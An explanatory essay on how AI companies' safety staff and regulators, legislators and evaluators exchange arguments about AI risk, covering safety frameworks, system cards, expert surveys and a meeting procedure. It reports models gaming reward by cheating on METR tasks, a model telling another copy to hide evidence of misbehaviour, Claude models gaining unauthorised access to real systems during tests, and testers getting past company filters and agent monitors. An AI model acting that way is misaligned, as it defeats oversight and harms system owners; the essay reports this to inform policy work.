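# How AI companies' safety staff and outside policy actors exchange arguments about AI risk

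## Who takes part, and what each side knows

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to find out how dangerous those models are. Regulators, legislators and campaigning organisations want to know the same thing, and some of them can write or enforce rules about it. They mostly cannot find out on their own, because the companies hold the models, test results and incident records. But the companies have no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. So the two sides exchange arguments through published test reports, confidential filings, briefings for legislators and outside researchers who work inside the companies.

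### The participants

On the company side, internal safety teams have the most direct knowledge. Their members study, test or reduce the risks of the developer's models. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, from late 2024, opens with Newton Cheng of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launching a thousand copies of an AI program with instructions to break into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated, and his team ran thousands of such tests that October. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, also includes in its safety teams the people who write its usage policies, watch how models behave after release and act against abuse.

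A company's policy team, which is separate from its safety staff, represents it to governments and the public. Lawyers and communications staff review material before it is shared outside the company. A legislative aide who has met with the company has often met only the policy team.

The outside policy actors are regulators, legislators and their aides, civil society groups, and government testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluators, outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's safety practices, work between the two sides. Roughly, their positions are these:

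| Participant | Wants from an exchange | Can decide | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | A check on its methods; outside support for precautions | What to test and what to recommend | Company leadership |
| Company policy team | Rules the company can work under | The position it argues in public, within leadership's line | Company leadership |
| Legal and communications staff | No leaked secrets, no avoidable liability | Often, whether a text may go out | Company leadership |
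| Regulator | Evidence of whether a company obeys the law | Whether to investigate or penalise, within its statute | Government, legislature and courts |
| Government testing institute | Early access to models and safeguards | What to test and what to tell government | Its ministry or department |
| Legislators and aides | An account they can turn into law and defend | Bills, hearings and votes; aides only advise | Voters; aides answer to their legislator |
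| Evaluator | Access, and freedom to publish | Its own findings | Its board and funders |
| Civil society group | Facts about effects on the people it speaks for | Its own campaigns and complaints | Members, trustees and funders |

Safety staff rarely make the final decisions at their own companies, so an outsider who has persuaded a safety researcher has not yet persuaded anyone who can hold back a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's internal experts draft its risk assessments, but under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the Long-Term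 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are informed afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Evaluators often come from the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI for three years before she left in 2022 and founded what became Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator. She told Time, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she wanted a neutral organisation to develop the tests. She also said she had been one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. Her background helps METR know what to ask for, but doesn't give it the power to insist on an answer.

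### What each side can see

Insiders know a great deal about models that the public has never used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about the models they use for their own research, engineering and safety testing. Outsiders usually lack this information, which includes how long a model works without a human steering it (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

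Company staff know some things that aren't written down. Outsiders may need interviews to learn, for example, the reasons for a decision and the options staff rejected. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees.

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this private. Figures on computing power could reveal a training run to a competitor, and a detailed account of safeguards could help an attacker get around them. Charnock and colleagues also give a less defensible reason, which is that a company may attract scrutiny if it admits its models run with little human oversight. They concede that no form of disclosure fully removes that worry, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads in a confidential version.

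*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that a regulator can face. The regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the law gives it jurisdiction, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown jurisdiction. The problem is harder when a model never leaves the company, because there is no public release for the regulator to notice. California and New York have now passed laws that provide for quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which helps, although the developer still chooses what to include.

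Outside policy actors also know things that safety staff may not. A regulator knows which evidence will survive a challenge in court and how firms behave once a rule costs them money. Legislators know which trade-offs their voters will accept. Civil society groups hear from people whom a system has already harmed, and some harms do not appear in a laboratory. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. Those models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than models without the tuning. They scored about as well on standard benchmarks, so a safety team that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the problem.

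Outsiders also catch technical faults that insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. UK AISI and CAISI had access to unreleased versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. They found ways past the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them.

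Anthropic has committed to explaining in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its staff may well be the best people to estimate the risks, but the people exposed to those risks have at least as good a claim to be heard on whether the benefits justify them. Bengio and colleagues observe that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's answer to that question before release.

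### Why a published score is not enough

Test scores may not close most of this gap. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer, on a set of software tasks to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

The model often cheated, exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

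METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its view of the model's behaviour drew partly on incidents that OpenAI reported, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR added that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to learn whether training was merely making models better at evading the monitors. An aide who had seen "11.3 hours" in a news story would not know any of this or realise that the story had left it out.

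### Four documents

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. Frameworks vary in what they include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve companies with a published framework included some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development.

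Companies' frameworks also change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since the third major version, issued in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Quoting a framework without its version and date risks holding a company to a promise it has withdrawn.

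A **system card** is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but none as High for AI self-improvement.

A **risk report** is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models and practices pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Each report covers the models on the market and some that only staff use. It must combine capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards into an overall assessment, whereas a system card can present only test results.

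A **safety case** is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for letting staff use a model under close monitoring therefore doesn't justify selling it to everyone. Unlike a risk report, which can conclude that the risk is high, a safety case fails if it cannot show that the system is safe enough.

Most of this began as voluntary practice. METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. At the end of 2024, the United States still had no binding rule that companies test their models for danger. California has since required large developers to publish a framework, and the EU has added a code of practice under its AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published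 a separate governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both. Companies still largely decide what access outsiders get. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Leading developers had by then signed a White House accord that commits them to outside auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

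### Facts, arguments and recommendations

People in these exchanges pass each other facts, arguments and recommendations, and each needs its own rules.

A claim that a model broke out of a test environment on a given day is a factual one, and it raises the questions of whether it is true and who may know. Procedures by which a company confirms what an employee told an evaluator address the first question, and confidentiality agreements and redactions address the second. Anthropic's listed grounds for redacting a risk report (legal duties, trade secrets, public safety, personal privacy) are all reasons to withhold facts.

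Outsiders can often test an argument about risk even when some of the facts behind it are secret. METR (2026) did so with the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of staff about their use of the models, much of it unpublished. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Testing an argument this way requires a right of reply and permission for the critic to publish.

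Recommendations involve values and authority as well as evidence, so it matters who makes them, on whose behalf, and what they stand to gain. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by making no specific policy recommendations in their report, which probably makes it easier for governments and companies that disagree about policy to use it.

In practice, a rule meant to keep facts confidential can easily restrict arguments too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Both sides informally understood the review as a check for secrets, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advised readers not to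 treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The same distinction is central to the dispute over three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies passing on any company secrets. Yet when the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, the company said it agreed with their recommendations. The two sides disagree about which facts, if any, left the company and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals, and their public statements cannot settle either point.

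## Finding where the two sides are not having the same argument

A safety researcher at an AI company and a legislative aide can talk for an hour, disagree, and leave without having discussed the same claim. This can happen when the two sides don't share a discourse, meaning a body of terms, arguments and standards of evidence that both know and can use. People who set up these exchanges often assume that insiders and outsiders do share one, which would leave only secrecy and conflicting interests as obstacles.

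OpenAI and the EU's AI Act use "high" to mean different things. When OpenAI treats a model as High for cybersecurity, it places the model at a capability level in its own framework. In the Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends mostly on a system's intended use. An official who works with the Act could mistake OpenAI's label for the legal category.

Safety staff and outside policy actors may not be having the same argument for several reasons. The argument may never have been written down, or the two sides may use one word for different things. One side may treat as settled something the other has never heard argued. Or both may understand the argument but want different evidence for it. It helps to find out which, because someone who has never heard the argument needs more than a definition, and a longer explanation won't help someone who already understands it and wants better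 evidence.

### Arguments that nobody wrote down

An outsider can read everything a safety team has published and still not know why its members are worried. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, was motivated by this problem. Its author thought many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices, and interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what the field had got wrong.

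The experts disagreed more than the author had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with its own goals seizes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. They also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some complained of too much theory, while others said safety people had helped the leading companies race each other or had ignored policy for too long.

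The interviews were loose conversations with a small and unrepresentative group, and the views are now more than two years old. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The group included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that many interviewees criticised. The counts are minimums, since someone who never mentioned takeover may still have believed in it. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that safety researchers do not share a single view, so an aide who has heard one researcher's argument should not assume that the researcher's colleagues would make the same one.

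The easiest fix is to ask for a written page before the meeting. It should include the steps of the argument and whether they are the view of one person, a team or the company.

### One word, several meanings

The word "safety" is itself a source of confusion. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 public documents about safety from three large developers of generative AI. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language establishes authority and makes some arrangements seem normal. The documents divide responsibility for safety among companies, users and governments without making clear who must answer for a failure. The companies present risk as broad and urgent, and as something to manage through constant monitoring, testing and gradual release. Governance in these documents mostly means internal committees, along with selective calls for regulation.

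De and colleagues use a much wider idea of safety, which includes equitable access, inclusion and accountability as well as the absence of harm. Company documents will nearly always fall short of that standard, and another reader might interpret the same passages more favorably. The study also covers what companies publish, which may differ from what their safety staff believe. But many civil society groups share the wider idea. When they hear that a model is "safe", they may reasonably ask who had a say in the decision, and a safety researcher's test results don't answer that question.

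Other common terms, such as "evaluation", cause similar confusion. A safety team usually means a set of tests that it runs on a model, while a civil servant often means a study of whether a programme achieved its aims. "We have evaluated the safeguards" could therefore mean that staff spent a week trying to get past them, or that somebody has judged them adequate.

A safety researcher may take "loss of control" to mean that a model works against its operators and resists correction, while an official responsible for power stations may take it to mean that an operator can't shut down a faulty system. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside reliability problems. They discuss risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter, which is where a reader who uses the phrase for people's declining say over their own lives would have to look.

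"Low risk" can mean that harm is unlikely, that a model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, or that the risk is small enough to accept. Only the third is a judgement about what society should tolerate, and a company that starts by claiming one of the first two can easily end up claiming the third.

Researchers and executives often quote a "P(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Even two people who both answer 10% may be worried about different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability.

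Agreement can hide the same confusion. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia, civil society and elsewhere to rate 50 practices that leading developers might adopt. Fifty-one replied. Their average rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, and 98% agreed that developers should have third parties audit their models. Company staff gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

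The apparent agreement may not extend to details. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey, and one can support "third-party audits" in a few seconds without deciding who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or who controls publication. In 2026, companies and outsiders were arguing about those details. Support was also weaker for some practices that would have passed information to others. Notifying a state actor before deployment and notifying affected parties each scored 0.9, and notifying other developers scored 0.4. Schuett and colleagues grouped government staff with consultants and other technology companies, so we cannot tell from their comparison whether regulators agreed with the companies.

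### Arguments that one side has never heard

Specialists tend to forget which of their premises are unfamiliar to others. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A safety researcher who worries that a model will resist correction often relies on this idea without stating it. A listener who doesn't know the idea may assume the researcher thinks software can become malicious.

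Even people who build AI may not know basic concepts from AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were safety researchers. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

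The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, that figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, a much stricter measure, so anyone who briefs from the abstract alone would misreport the finding.

Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could switch off a system that misbehaved and that the catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents who were more familiar with safety ideas were more likely to hold the second view. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

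Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read the safety literature. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

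Field also tested whether reading one of four passages, assigned at random, would change respondents' opinions. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This result doesn't support the hope that reading the right essay is enough to persuade a sceptic, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

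The answers also show why an organiser shouldn't sort people into believers and opponents. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who holds both views may support a good deal of safety work while rejecting the reasons that safety researchers usually give for it.

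Field did not survey legislators or regulators, who presumably know the technical terms less well than AI researchers do. Campaign groups such as ControlAI brief lawmakers directly, so a company researcher may meet an aide who knows only a campaigner's version of the argument. It helps to ask what the aide has already heard before explaining anything.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

If misunderstanding were the main problem, long and careful discussion should bring the two sides closer to agreement. An adversarial collaboration can test this. People who disagree work together, usually with neutral moderators, to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

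*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought in 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

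The project defined catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output or population below a very low level for a million years. Participants debated on an online forum, and each had a one-to-one video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover". That person's estimate fell because the definition of catastrophe excluded such a takeover, which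 an outsider could not tell from the percentages alone.

The sceptics and the concerned group understood each other fairly well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, summarised it in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. In a final survey, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. But a reader of the summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The concerned group's answers also had no separate entry for the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon to expect AI that dangerous.

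The omissions might only mean that people found those arguments weak, since the survey asked for the best three. But much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

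The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

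The remaining difference was largely about what counts as proof. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see real systems do dangerous things. The concerned group was more willing to reason from theory, and its members said they would learn most from progress, or the lack of it, in research on keeping AI under control. One commenter on the summary thought this difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whichever side has to make them.

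The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent regulators and company staff. The project also predates most of the evidence that people now argue about. But the participants had far more time and goodwill than people in a first meeting will have, and they still did not converge. Other fields have had somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. They seldom gave up their original theory, but often gained a more precise idea of where it held.

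A company and a regulator should probably aim for that kind of precision. They may not need to agree on the probability. One sceptic in the AI project argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Working together without agreeing on meanings

Historians and sociologists of science have studied how groups cooperate when they don't share a theory or even a vocabulary. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison took the idea of "trading zones" from anthropologists' accounts of peoples who trade goods while attaching quite different meanings to them. He argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics similarly disagreed about a lot but worked out local rules for exchanging results and equipment. They also developed simplified languages for the purpose, which Galison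 compared to traders' pidgins, and some of these grew into full languages. In wartime radar laboratories, for example, physicists and engineers had to find a common way of talking to build a working device.

A regulator and a safety team could create a trading zone around incidents. They would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity, and what the company reports about its response. They could do this without the regulator accepting any theory of how models acquire goals or the researcher mastering administrative law. This works only while each side has something the other needs. If the company supplies all the data and can stop whenever it likes, it will probably end up deciding what the shared terms mean.

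Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989) for something that different groups can each use in their own way while still recognising it as the same thing. The paper studies a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories of evolution and environment. Its patron wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife, amateur collectors shared some of her enthusiasm, and trappers wanted money. They could all work with the same specimens, maps and standard forms for field notes.

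People use safety frameworks and system cards for different purposes. Safety staff may use a framework to argue for more testing, lawyers may treat it as a list of promises to limit, and a regulator may compare it with what the company did. That flexibility is useful until a decision depends on one disputed phrase. If a framework says the company will "sufficiently reduce" a risk before release, everyone can accept the sentence and discover only when a model is ready to ship that they disagree about what counts as sufficient. The two sides need to agree on the meaning of the few phrases that trigger action, but can leave the others vague.

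### The International AI Safety Report as a common text

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt at a common reference text. The series grew out of the summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to that edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, but the independent writers had the final say. An organiser can therefore give it to both sides without seeming to favour either.

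The International AI Safety Report gives company safety staff and outside policy actors a shared way to categorize risks, with chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It also describes their disagreement over how much evidence to require before acting in terms that either side could accept. Under what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

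The forewords show how much room for interpretation remains. The British minister for AI says a shared understanding of AI can build trust, speed up adoption and bring growth. His Indian counterpart ties AI safety to inclusion and asks for fair access to computing power and data. Bengio writes about understanding risks. This fits the pattern Star and Griesemer described, in which different groups use the same object but interpret it differently.

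The Report has some weaknesses as a shared text. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so groups that work on those subjects will find less of their argument in the new one. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the published list of countries that nominated members of the advisory panel.

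The text also goes out of date quickly. It states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Four months later, METR's tentative estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate requires success only half the time. Two people each citing one of the figures in a meeting could argue for a long time without disagreeing about what AI agents can do.

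The Report is most useful for agreeing on what the threats are and what the public evidence was at the start of 2026. By design, it leaves open how much risk is too much and what to do about it, so the two sides have to settle those questions themselves.

### A first meeting

A first meeting can do a lot without any confidential information, because its purpose is to find the disagreement. It needs about an hour and someone to chair it whom neither side employs. The procedure borrows from adversarial collaboration:

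1. The side with a claim sends it in advance, in two or three sentences. (Wording it so that others can test it takes some care.)
2. The other side restates the claim aloud until its owner accepts the restatement. Then they swap roles. Each side finishes by asking, "What is your best argument that I left out?"
3. Together they decide whether they disagree about the threat, the evidence, the threshold for action or the remedy.
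4. Each side names a finding that would change its position, before anyone goes looking for it.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the INSEAD business school on AI debates in the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disputes differently, dividing the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the procedure above, most definitional problems should become clear during the restatement. Factual and causal disputes belong under threat or evidence, and moral ones usually under the threshold. The four headings here have the advantage of following the order in which an institution has to make its decisions.

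Suppose a safety researcher tells an analyst at a state regulator, "Our staff can safely use the new model internally, because our monitoring would catch it if it tried to get around its controls."

The analyst restates the claim as "the model hasn't caused any harm inside the company". The researcher replies that the claim is about what the monitoring would notice, including things that haven't happened yet. On the second try, they agree on "If the model tried to deceive or disable its monitors, a person would find out in time to stop it."

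Then the researcher tries to restate the analyst's position: "You think the model is dangerous." The analyst doesn't think that. Her position is that she can't tell, because nobody outside the company has tested the monitoring. Asked what the researcher left out, she adds that the company also chooses which incidents she hears about. They can now fill in a table:

| Possible disagreement | Safety researcher | Regulator's analyst | Result |
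|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The model evades its monitors | The same, and staff might misuse the model | Agreed, once they set staff misuse aside for another meeting |
| Evidence | Internal tests went well and staff know of no missed attempt | A monitor's own records can't show what it missed | Disputed |
| Threshold | Catching most attempts is enough, since people also review important changes | The company should name a figure before testing | Unclear |
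| Remedy | Keep using the model and improve the monitoring | Let outsiders test the monitoring before wider use | Depends on the rows above |

The analyst's objection is serious because METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. But the researcher may also be right about this system, and the two of them can't settle the question by talking.

To find out whether evidence is the problem, the chair asks both of them to suppose that outside testers stage 100 attempts to get past the monitoring, and it catches 99. Would the analyst then accept internal use? If she would, the dispute is about evidence, and a test could resolve it. If she still objects, she either has a stricter threshold or is worried about a threat she hasn't mentioned. For example, she may think staged attempts don't resemble what a more capable model would do. In that case, they should discuss the design of the test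 before anyone pays for it.

Next, suppose the monitoring catches only 60. The researcher might still not recommend that the company restrict the model, because it is useful and competitors have similar ones. In that case, more testing won't bring the two sides closer, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A safety researcher usually has no authority to decide that for his company, so the next meeting should include someone who does.

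The chair ends by writing down the version of the claim that both sides accepted, the row of the table where they disagree, and the results that each said would change its mind. Both sides should approve the note before they leave. A legislator with only twenty minutes can't go through all this, but an aide can do most of it by email beforehand.

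## Writing risk claims that outsiders can test

The researcher and the analyst in the last example eventually agreed that if the model tried to deceive or disable its monitors, a person would find out in time to stop it. An outsider still couldn't test that claim, because it doesn't name the model or the work the model does, and "in time" could mean a minute or a week.

A claim that outsiders can test has eight parts:

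1. The harm: what would go wrong, and how badly.
2. The models and uses that the claim covers.
3. The evidence for it.
4. The assumptions that the evidence depends on.
5. Who checked it, and who chose them.
6. What the company withheld, and why.
7. What finding would change the conclusion.
8. The decision that depends on it.

All eight fit in a paragraph. With invented figures, the researcher might write:

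> Until the end of March, our staff will use Model X to write and run research code. We are worried that it might disable or mislead its monitors and then corrupt the training of our other models. If it tried, we think a person would learn of it within an hour. We staged 200 attempts, and the monitoring alerted someone within the hour in 194 of them. We are assuming that a real attempt would look like a staged one. Our own staff designed and ran the test, and nobody outside the company has checked it. We are withholding the design of the monitors because publishing it would help someone evade them. We would stop unsupervised use if outside testers got more than one attempt in twenty past the monitoring, or if we found a real attempt that it had missed. Our head of research will rely on this claim when deciding whether the model can run overnight.

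The analyst may still disagree, but she now knows what to challenge. She can ask for an outside test, question whether real attempts would look like staged ones, or object that one in twenty is too many. She can also see that the claim is about overnight research and gives her no reason to accept a public release.

### "Very low" in July, "low" in September

Anthropic's 2026 ratings of misalignment risk show how much information readers can lose when a claim is reduced to a word or two. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low" in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) and "low" in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026). A legislator who compared the two ratings might wrongly conclude that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model.

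The full statement in July was about the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially enable. Anthropic called that risk very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed earlier in the year. So the rating covered Anthropic's models as a group, and it applied to Opus 5 only through Anthropic's judgment that adding the model did not raise the risk.

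The rating then changed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, more than a month before Opus 5.5. The next system card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explained on 1 September that Anthropic now considered the risk "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote only that its assessment "remains" low.

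In the eight-part form, the two claims look like this:

| Part | Opus 5, July | Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable | "Catastrophic harm from misalignment" |
| Models and uses | Anthropic's models as a group | The same, carried over from the August risk report |
| Evidence | Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5; tests of its behaviour; monitoring of training and staff use | The argument in the August risk report; tests of the new model's behaviour |
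| Assumptions | Suspecting a test did not change the model's behaviour much; monitoring would have caught anything serious | The same, and the incidents are not signs of something worse |
| Who checked | Mostly Anthropic, with some tests by UK AISI | METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release |
| Withheld | Parts of an earlier risk assessment that the rating builds on | Parts of the August risk report |
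| What would change it | No stated finding | Incidents had already changed it once |
| Decision | Release of Opus 5 | Release of Opus 5.5 |

Readers have to infer some of these entries. Anthropic addresses the first assumption by saying that Opus 5 sometimes appeared to know it was in a test, but that this was unlikely to have undermined the company's conclusions. Anthropic leaves the second assumption implicit when it reports that its monitoring found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight, which is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected them. To test the July rating of "very low", a reader also needs the Fable 5 system card and the Mythos Preview assessment, which the rating refers to. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of the assessment.

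*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July, just after the July card came out, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, UK AISI reported another from its own testing. Anthropic had found its three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth Anthropic case, from January 2026, six months before the company rated the risk very low. Anthropic found that case in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

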